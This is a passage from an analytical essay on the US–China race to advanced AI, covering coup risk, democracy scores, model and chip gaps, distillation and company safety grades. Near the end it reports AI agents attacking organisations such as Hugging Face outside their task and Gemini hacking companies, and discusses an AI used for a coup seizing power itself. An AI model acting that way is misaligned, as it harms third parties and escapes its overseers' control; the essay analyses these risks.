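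The argument shows that such a coup is possible, but gives little idea of how likely it is. Robot armies take years to build, and a legislature would see the order. Officers and civil servants have an obvious interest in not making themselves unnecessary. But the same leaders could say that a rival was automating its army faster. Politicians might find secret loyalties harder to notice than robots, but plotters would have to fool every auditor, including those with good AI of their own.

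Much less would need to change in China. The leadership already controls the courts and the press, and the army swears loyalty to the Party. Xi Jinping does depend on other Party members, but AI could free him from that dependence too. So AI could weaken restraints in both countries, but the United States has more restraints to lose. This makes the difference between the two systems smaller than it looks today, but doesn't remove it.

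### A company, a president or the public

"Democratic control" of AI can mean that an American company controls it, that the president does, or that the public does through laws, courts and elections. Only the last of these is democratic. A chief executive who took orders from nobody would be unaccountable even if the company were based in the United States.

Amodei thinks AI companies are less dangerous than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power is illegal. But they have the datacentres, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users whose opinions they could manipulate. In a LessWrong debate, one participant preferred to trust the heads of American AI companies over the Chinese Communist Party. Another replied that no government would leave such power in private hands,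 just as the United States would not have let a private company keep the first atomic bomb. If that is right, whether the US president can be trusted matters more than whether the chief executives can.

Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He argues that existing law may not be enough, because the US government could probably record every conversation held in a public place without breaching the constitution. It has never had enough staff to listen to them all, but AI could transcribe everything and work out who was loyal. His main fear about autonomous weapons is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee their use.

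The public's usual ways of checking a government are slow. Voters can replace a president every four years, and lawsuits often take longer than that. If the decisive period in AI lasts a few months, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think it might, whoever is in office will make most of the choices.

### Democracy in the United States

American checks on the executive have recently weakened. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden scores 179 countries by asking experts about each one. Its rating of liberal democracy in the United States fell by 24% during 2025, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, the score dropped from 0.75 to 0.57. That is lower than the score of any other member of the Group of Seven rich democracies, according to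 figures from the Pew Research Center. In *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), Nord, Altman and colleagues no longer classify the country as a liberal democracy. They still classify it as an electoral democracy, which means that its elections remain free and fair, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains. The American score is back at its 1965 level, Democracy Without Borders reports.

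Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) describes a much smaller fall. It gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates the country "Free". That is the lowest American score since the scale began in 2002, and the same as South Africa's, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). China scores 9 and Russia 12, according to IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground*. The United States therefore scores 72 points higher than China, six times the 12 points it has lost in twenty years.

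A defender of racing can fairly point to that gap. Americans can still criticise their government and vote it out, which people in China cannot do. But for AI, which institutions have weakened matters more than the overall decline. V-Dem describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, and Freedom House's reasons for lowering the US score, as quoted by Democracy Without Borders, include "legislative dysfunction and executive dominance". Congress and the courts would have to restrain a president who had advanced AI, and a country can hold honest elections for some time after its legislature and courts have stopped restraining the executive.

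Both sets of scores are already somewhat out of date. V-Dem's describe the situation on 31 December 2025, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, so they do not cover the midterm elections of November 2026. Staffan Lindberg, who co-wrote V-Dem's report, called those elections "a critical test" in the V-Dem Institute's (2026) announcement of the report. Neither organisation rates how a government treats foreigners, who make up most of the people an American victory would affect.

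### Past record, present leaders and unmatched power

People debating which country should win often move from the average records of democracies and dictatorships to Trump and Xi, and then to predictions about what a victor would do with power that nobody could resist. These comparisons need different evidence and may have different answers.

Democracies have a far better average record at home than authoritarian states. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, whereas Mao's Great Leap Forward caused one that killed tens of millions of people. Sen thought this was because elected governments have to answer to the hungry. But he had also studied the Bengal famine of 1943, in which perhaps three million people died under British rule. Britain was a democracy, but the Bengalis could not vote its government out. If AI gave the United States control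 over other countries, their people could not vote out the American government either, and American democracy would help them only if American voters cared enough about them.

A comparison of present leaders depends on who is in office when advanced AI arrives, and that could change quickly on either side. The V-Dem score shows how much can change in a single year, and Xi is 73. Supporters of the United States sometimes reply to criticism of Trump by saying that the next administration will probably be better. That is a reasonable expectation, but it supports developing the technology later rather than sooner, if the lead would last that long.

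There is very little evidence about how governments behave after gaining unmatched power. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, which is mildly encouraging. But it had few bombs at first, and another war would have needed millions of soldiers and the support of voters who had just been through one. These limits would have restrained American leaders whatever they privately wanted. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a leader would do if machines could replace the soldiers and the voters' consent no longer mattered.

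The evidence on how leaders behave with few restraints favours the democracies a little. China's leaders already face few restraints at home, and outsiders can see how they behave. They have used AI-based surveillance in repressing the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. No American president has had so few restraints, so it is harder to predict how one would behave, and he might behave just as badly. However, people who reach the top in either system usually want power a great deal, and those most likely to win a struggle for control of AI may want it more than most.

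### When the makers' values stop mattering

All of these comparisons assume that AI does what its makers want. If the winner loses control, it matters very little whether a democracy or a dictatorship built the system. If the winner has an even chance of keeping control, the expected difference between an American and a Chinese victory is halved. The formula in the previous section accounts for this by giving the rival's future the value *a* only if there is no catastrophe.

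People who most fear losing control of AI have the least reason to care who wins the race, unless one side is more careful. People who expect AI to be easy to control have more reason to fear a Chinese victory, but they should also worry about an American coup, because AI would obey the plotters too. It is hard to see why control would be difficult enough to defeat American plotters but no obstacle to the Chinese government.

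A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* noticed that a coup could also cause a loss of control over the AI. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the means of doing so, and can't easily have people supervise it, because the point of using AI was to do without people. A system with its own aims could then take the power for itself.

In an intermediate case, AI systems act on the values their developers trained into them and do not simply obey whoever owns them. Chinese regulations already require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI from a free country would probably have more liberal values, while conceding that the American government already uses some AI oppressively. If that is right, the country where an AI was developed could matter long after its developers stopped giving it orders. It would matter most if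 they had trained the AI to refuse unlawful commands from its own government, but a government in a race may not want to buy such a system.

### The debate about a Chinese victory

Participants on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom take the risk of catastrophe seriously, disagree about whether a Chinese victory would be much worse. Those who think it would be mostly argue that democratic governments are more accountable. One wrote that a government that has to win elections will let public opinion influence how it uses AI. Once factories can run and copy themselves, this participant argued, such a government could make the whole world much richer at almost no cost to itself, and would have a selfish reason to do so as well as a generous one, because it would gain grateful allies. Another thought the Chinese Communist Party would see AI as a way to enforce loyalty among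 its own members, and that AI might do this better than officials can.

The most common reply concerned foreign policy. A participant who lived in neither country thought the United States more violent and reckless than China, and asked whether anyone had made an unselfish case for an American victory. Another remarked that people who live far from both countries are more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China, which is true of the last few decades. Nobody in the discussion had an answer when the first participant added that China may have fought fewer wars only because it was weaker, and might behave differently with the best weapons in the world.

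Others objected to the way people ask the question. A contributor from Norway disliked the "we" in remarks that "we" must beat China, and suggested that people who fear Xi becoming a god-emperor should say so without referring to the country. Another participant complained that Americans seem to expect "democracy" to be in charge of advanced AI, when whoever held office at the time would be in charge.

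In a longer essay on the subject, one writer tested the belief that China must not win and finished unsure of it. The writer noted that the US government also uses AI for war and espionage, and that a country that shares its wealth so unevenly may not share the wealth from AI any better. The writer also cited a Gallup poll in which both countries had more critics than admirers around the world. The writer still slightly preferred an American victory, but as a citizen of an American ally, and could see why many other people would not. A commenter conceded that superintelligence under the present American government might be no better than under the Chinese Communist Party, but expected the next administration to be less bad than Trump's.

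Most of these critics live in rich countries that the United States protects, so their doubts don't represent opinion outside the West, which is divided. In the yearly survey of Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people by Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a narrow majority said they would side with China in 2024 and with the United States in 2025 if forced to choose. Iraqis have had more to fear from the United States than from China, while a Filipino fisherman who meets Chinese coastguard ships in Philippine waters may fear China more. These examples don't concern advanced AI, but they do show that the preference for an American victory is weaker among people outside the United States.

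### How large the difference is

The evidence suggests that people living directly under the winner would be much better off if it were the United States rather than China. Almost anyone would rather be a critic of the government in the United States than in China, and AI would make a critic's position in China worse. The difference is smaller and much less certain for everyone else. An American victory would probably still be better for them, because American institutions might survive it and a government with courts and elections has a better chance of correcting its mistakes, but those institutions have never given foreigners much protection.

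Even a large difference shrinks once one allows for what could go wrong on the winning side. As an illustration, if a victorious democracy had a one-in-four chance of becoming a dictatorship no better than China's, a quarter of the difference would disappear. If there were also a one-in-three chance that the winner, whichever country it was, lost control of its AI, a third of the remainder would disappear too, leaving half the original difference to justify the risks of racing.

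niplav's simulation gave an American victory 0.95 and a Chinese one 0.8, on a scale where extinction scored 0. That gap is a defensible guess, and so is one two or three times as wide. It is much harder to defend scores that put a Chinese victory close to extinction. More than a billion people live under the Chinese government now, and few of them would presumably prefer that humanity did not exist. To reach anything comparable to extinction, China would have to gain power over the whole world, use it to impose totalitarian rule, and then keep that rule going after the present leaders were dead. Each of these is possible, and AI makes all of them easier, but Caplan gave only a 5% chance to a lasting totalitarian world government from any source in a thousand years. He wrote that before modern AI, and might reasonably choose a higher number today. Someone who puts the chance close to certainty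 if China wins needs evidence that Chinese leaders want to rule the world and could do it.

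## What the argument assumes about the rival's capabilities and aims

The argument for racing assumes that the rival could be first to build AI that would let it rule the world, and that it would choose to do so. But a government that wants to rule the world may be unable to build such AI, or it may have the ability and prefer to use its chips for something else.

Premise 1, that someone will probably build advanced AI soon, is the easier part to defend. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) measures programming tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The length of tasks that AI completes half the time has been doubling about every four months. If this continued for two or three more years, AI systems would do work that takes a person months or years. Most mental work isn't programming, and the trend could slow, but hardly anyone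 in the dispute about China relies on these objections.

Premise 2 is that an authoritarian rival is likely to reach advanced AI first if democracies hold back. This is harder to judge, partly because "hold back" can mean stopping or slowing down. China would eventually overtake a country that stopped. Whether it would overtake one that slowed down depends on how far behind China is and how much of its progress it makes independently.

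### How many months behind

Several groups have tried to measure the gap, in months, between the best American and Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and every model to lead it since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. scaling01 studied Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors his own estimate in May, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026).

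| Estimate | What it compares | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country since 2023, on Epoch's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests CAISI chose | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's figures, as CAISI interprets them | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
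| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on an index weighted towards everyday tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Liang Wenfeng | Chinese AI in general | 12 to 18 months |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because they come from different tests. On public mathematics tests, the model scored within three points of the best American model. It scored 44% against 78% on a private programming test, and 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles that are mostly secret. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can prepare a model for questions it has seen. CAISI also committed to its tests before it knew the results. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern in models that anyone can download, which trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

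First impressions of a rival's capabilities can quickly mislead, as they did with Kimi K3. On 18 July, two days after its release, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, the British and American testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. When asked to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the American models gained full control in 20 of 41 attempts on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Still, in one try out of ten Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and that matters more to a company with poor defences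 than which country leads.

*Red Lines*, a report on Chinese AI systems, argues for judging danger by what those systems can do, not only by how far behind they are. This is sensible advice about defence, but it does little to support the case for racing, because a Chinese model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous to the hospital even if an American model is better.

All but one of the figures in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Premise 2 depends more on how long China will take to match what the United States has now, and that period is longer if the United States has been speeding up. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and expected it to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in March 2027. That would be a lag of eleven months, though the forecast depends on the trend continuing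 and on an estimated score for Mythos.

The gap has probably changed since the summer, but reports differ on the direction. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says that Moonshot's newest model took 93 days to match an American one, though it still trails the best. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap could grow from the present three to six months to nine if they lost the ability to learn from American models' outputs, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh summarises in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (2026). None of these figures covers unreleased models, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best ones.

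### Chips, electricity and use

China is much further behind in compute than in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the computers could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

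The 7% figure compares two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each unit of memory, so Huawei is unlikely to catch up soon.

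Counting only chips inside China would still understate what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. In 2026 they rented about a million H100s' worth, roughly twelve times the capacity of Horinger, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Parekh reports that Moonshot depended heavily on rented chips to train Kimi K3. Since 19 November, data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, have needed an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to get one. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

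China's greatest advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a construction programme, including giant floating wind turbines, that could help China narrow the gap. But China has fewer data centres to use that power than its reputation suggests. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put Chinese data-centre capacity of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts and American capacity at 56. They add that published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen, which makes any single figure uncertain. For now, the evidence supports Amodei's view that chips are the tightest bottleneck over Aschenbrenner's expectation that it would be power. That could change if Chinese memory production grows as fast as Epoch expects.

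Having the best model is also different from using AI widely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, cars and hospitals. The Cipher Brief says China has advantages in deploying AI. The evidence on military use is mixed. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a Taiwan-based analyst who thinks China may be ahead in drone swarms. Another article in The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months has almost no military value, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

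That is a problem for both sides of the debate. If wide use matters most, China could become more powerful than the United States without ever having the best model, and racing to build a better one would not prevent this. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could design the weapons and run the factories, so a short lead in models would turn into a lead in everything else. But then what matters is who leads at that moment, and today's user numbers are very weak evidence of that.

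### How a follower keeps up

The rival is only about seven months behind, despite having a small fraction of the leader's compute, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading. The leader has to try many ideas that fail, while the follower learns from a product launch that something is possible, and often learns from papers and departing employees roughly how to do it.

Distillation is a more direct method, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, or has the stronger model grade its own model's work. This passes on some of the stronger model's skill for far less than it cost to develop. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, accuses Chinese developers of doing this through unauthorised access to American models. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that they don't need to breach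 any Pentagon system, because the models the Pentagon relies on are publicly available. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* says that it can't take a follower all the way to the frontier.

A rival that stole a copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, would have the model without having trained it. The rival would still need chips to run it and people who knew how to build the next one.

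All three methods mean that a leader who speeds up also speeds up the rival. Suppose the leader makes twelve units of progress a year and the rival is six units, or six months, behind. The rival makes six units a year through its own research and another six through copying, which adds progress at a yearly rate equal to its distance behind. It therefore stays six months behind. If a system is 24 units ahead of the leader, the leader reaches it in 24 months and the rival in 30.

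If the leader doubles its speed, it reaches the system in 12 months. The rival falls further behind at first, but that leaves it more to copy, so it speeds up too and arrives in about 20 months. Racing has lengthened the leader's lead by two months and brought the rival's system forward by ten.

If the leader stopped instead, the rival would catch up in about eight months. It would then have nobody to copy and would need more than four and a half years in all to reach the same system. So premise 2 is true of a permanent stop, but the winning rival would advance much more slowly than it does now as a follower. If the leader kept its old speed and halved the rate of copying, its lead would gradually grow from six months to twelve.

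These figures are illustrative, and the important one, how much of China's progress comes from its own research, is unknown. A rival that did nearly all its own research would hardly speed up when the leader did, so racing would gain the leader much more time. But the DeepSeek researchers guess that losing access to American models' outputs would set them back at least three months, which suggests that copying matters. American companies have been trying to prevent copying since September. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that the newest American models carry a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts.

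### What China is trying to build

The best evidence that someone in China is trying to build advanced AI is a transcript, leaked in July, of a meeting between DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and investors. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main path to artificial general intelligence and treats products as by-products. He won't make video generators because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence. According to 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), his next step is AI that learns continually as it works, followed by AI that helps develop its own successors. He called this a gradual singularity. He wanted to cut the American lead to six or even three months with a fraction of the compute.

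The South China Morning Post had reported the same commitment from Liang in June, before the leak, which makes it less likely that he was only exaggerating to raise money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has stated similar ambitions. He told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that general AI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the final goal.

The Chinese government's aims may differ from those of company heads. Herman thinks the government is trying to dominate AI, and dates its mobilisation to May 2017, when Google's program AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. That July, the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence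 or general-purpose AI, so people who disagree about the government's aims can each cite it as support. Fortune (2026) reports that a state AI fund has also invested in DeepSeek.

The other view is that Beijing mostly wants AI for industry. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasise self-reliance and practical applications. The government's "AI Plus" plan of that August set adoption targets, such as 90% for AI agents and smart devices by 2030, but none for superintelligence. Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise argues that official priorities and a shortage of resources push Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

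The distribution of chips supports this view. In May Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a quarter of what Horinger alone holds. A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide the world's future would surely have given more chips to the laboratory most devoted to building it. The Manhattan Project took materials from other wartime programmes, but nothing public suggests that Beijing is diverting resources to DeepSeek in the same way.

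However, a country that can't win a short race to advanced AI has good reason to say it is pursuing longer-term goals. China's leaders might talk differently if they had as many chips as the United States, and an official who became convinced that superintelligence was close could change the policy within weeks. Fear of American AI might change it too. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found military researchers worried that American AI could help to find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, already sees American controls and Chinese responses reinforcing each other.

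On present evidence, Chinese companies are pursuing general AI with some official support, but the government is not running a crash programme to get it first. That is enough to support premise 2 if democracies stopped for good. It is much weaker support for the claim that China would overtake the United States if the United States merely slowed down, because China has far fewer chips and would have to pass the country it has been copying. Rapley also reports that Beijing has no intention of slowing down to ease American worries. So an American pause would not by itself lead China to pause, but China would not be racing if it only continued at the same pace.

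### The missile gap

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who say pacing AI development would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. He compares them to Americans in the late 1950s who believed the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States.

They had some reason to. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Over the next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. That August an American spy satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. As more arrived, analysts searched them for launch sites, which were large and hard to hide, and found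 very few. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled that a month earlier the head of the American bomber and missile force had estimated that the Soviets had about a thousand missiles. Ellsberg learned that they had four. The United States had about forty, so the gap was ten to one in its favour.

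Ellsberg also concluded that he and his colleagues had misunderstood Soviet aims. The Soviet Union had four years to build hundreds of missiles but chose not to. A government planning a surprise attack, or hoping to dominate the world by threatening one, would have built them. This correction had little effect on American plans, and the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

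Vagle's comparison suits chips better than models. A 25-fold advantage in chip production is larger than the missile advantage of 1961, and satellite photographs have again helped to reveal it. But Chinese models are good, and anyone can download one to test it. Today's proponents of racing also usually agree that the United States is ahead, so if they are overestimating China, they are wrong about how soon it could overtake the United States.

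Governments also underestimate rivals. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one eight weeks later. They had copied the American design, which they got from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Some officials think the United States is now underestimating China in a similar way. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, said in December that China's military was adding AI to its targeting networks at "a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*).

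The Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a good reason to distrust confident claims that China is years away from advanced AI, but a weaker reason to race, because the United States had already built the bomb first. Soviet spies shortened the American lead by stealing American work, and building the bomb faster would only have let them steal it sooner.

### Why estimates may lean one way

Overestimates of rivals are probably more common than underestimates, at least among people whose job is to prepare for the worst, so the errors would not cancel out over time. Analysts may be blamed for a disaster if they miss a real threat, but if they warn of one that never appears, they can say the warning worked. Secrecy makes this bias worse because analysts who lack information assume the rival is doing what they would do, as Compton did with the Germans in 1942.

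Competition for budgets also encourages high estimates of a rival's strength. In the missile-gap years, the US Air Force, which would receive most of the new missiles, made the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made lower ones. The rival may also help inflate the figures. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Moonshot has a similar interest in choosing the tests on which Kimi K3 does best, and an American company that wants fewer rules or more public money has little reason to correct an exaggerated view of its rival.

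Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the American chip controls of October 2022 owed much to a few officials and researchers who knew one another. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, so he presumably feared AI itself and not only China. It would therefore be unfair to treat every warning about China as a sales pitch.

Interests can also lead people to underestimate a rival. A supporter of export controls wants to show that they work, and may dismiss Huawei too quickly. Liang was asking investors for money when he blamed China's lag on a shortage of compute, which money could help to fix. He heads a leading Chinese laboratory, yet he put the lag at 12 to 18 months, while the American government's testers put it at eight. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives his range as 6 to 18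 months, which includes the testers' figure.

Analysts judging China's progress today have better evidence than the analysts of 1957 had. Independent testers can examine the models that Chinese companies release, and satellites can photograph the data centres. Neither would reveal a better training method that a Chinese laboratory had kept secret. DeepSeek's open releases make such a secret less likely for now, and Liang told investors that he would not hold back a stronger model. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, outsiders would know much less, and their estimates of China's capabilities would probably rise whether or not the models had improved.

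## What the argument assumes about the rival's carefulness

Some proponents of racing fear what an authoritarian government would do with advanced AI, and they also confidently expect its laboratories to be more likely than those in democracies to lose control of it. Bauschard quotes Amodei's September 2026 claim that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. Anyone can download a Chinese model and test it, but it is much harder to find out how carefully its developers worked.

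Amodei added that Chinese projects might avoid these risks and then dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard complains that Amodei treats AI as an obedient tool of governments whenever he discusses China. The complaint is a little unfair here, since the first half of Amodei's sentence is about AI that Chinese developers fail to control. The assumption that American companies will do better is weaker, and Amodei's own essay contains some of the best evidence against it.

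### Failures at the leading companies

The OpenAI agents whose 2026 attacks alarmed Amodei targeted organisations including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attacks were unrelated to the agents' task. Amodei cites an investigation published in August by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and writes that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

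He thinks dismissing this as one company's failure would be a mistake, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who now campaigns for AI regulation, makes the same point. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

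American companies do not reliably prevent alignment failures, but it doesn't follow that Chinese companies do any better. Counting published incidents would not show which do better, because a company that watches its agents closely and admits what they did will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't look. OpenAI's failure became public, an outside group investigated it, and the head of a competing company wrote about what everyone should learn from it, which is much better than if nobody had spoken about it.

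METR has also examined how well Anthropic can tell whether its models are safe. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

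METR's reasoning poses a problem for Amodei's comparison. If American models are safe for now mostly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, then Chinese models, which are several months behind, are probably safe for the same reason. The difference in carefulness would start to matter once models were capable enough that only good safeguards and training could prevent a catastrophe, and METR doubts that Anthropic has shown it is ready for that stage.

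### Grades, tests and laws

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of companies on the same measures. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. The table leaves out Mistral, a French company that came last.

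| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D | F |
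| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F | F |

The top three American companies are well ahead of all the Chinese ones, especially in risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and whether outsiders can check them. The other two, Meta and xAI, do much worse. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba beat them on current harms, and the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. On the underlying scores, the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about two grade points, while the gap between the American and Chinese averages is about one. Someone who wants a careful developer to win should therefore care a good deal about which American company wins.

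"Existential safety" is the measure closest to Amodei's claim, because it covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+, and reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Anthropic and OpenAI still did better than the Chinese companies, but a D+ is little evidence that they are preventing the danger.

These grades measure openness as well as care. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did the American company xAI. The institute gave reviewers notes on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits of disclosure. This probably helped, but reviewers still could not see tests that a company had kept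 private. The index also leaves out Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

A count of published test results has the same weakness. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine models had results by launch day. This is a poor record of disclosure, but the companies may have run tests they did not publish. The figure also cannot show how far apart the two countries are without an American count made in the same way.

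Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai took a precaution in August. It announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic was more cautious with its Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to Mythos, and in June it released a version with more safeguards to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend that version. Z.ai's two-week delay is short, given that it cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

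DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the index came out. On 3 December 2026 it issued one covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the more capable models before DeepSeek releases their weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will also test these models without the filters that its website and programming interface use, because people who download the weights won't have those filters.

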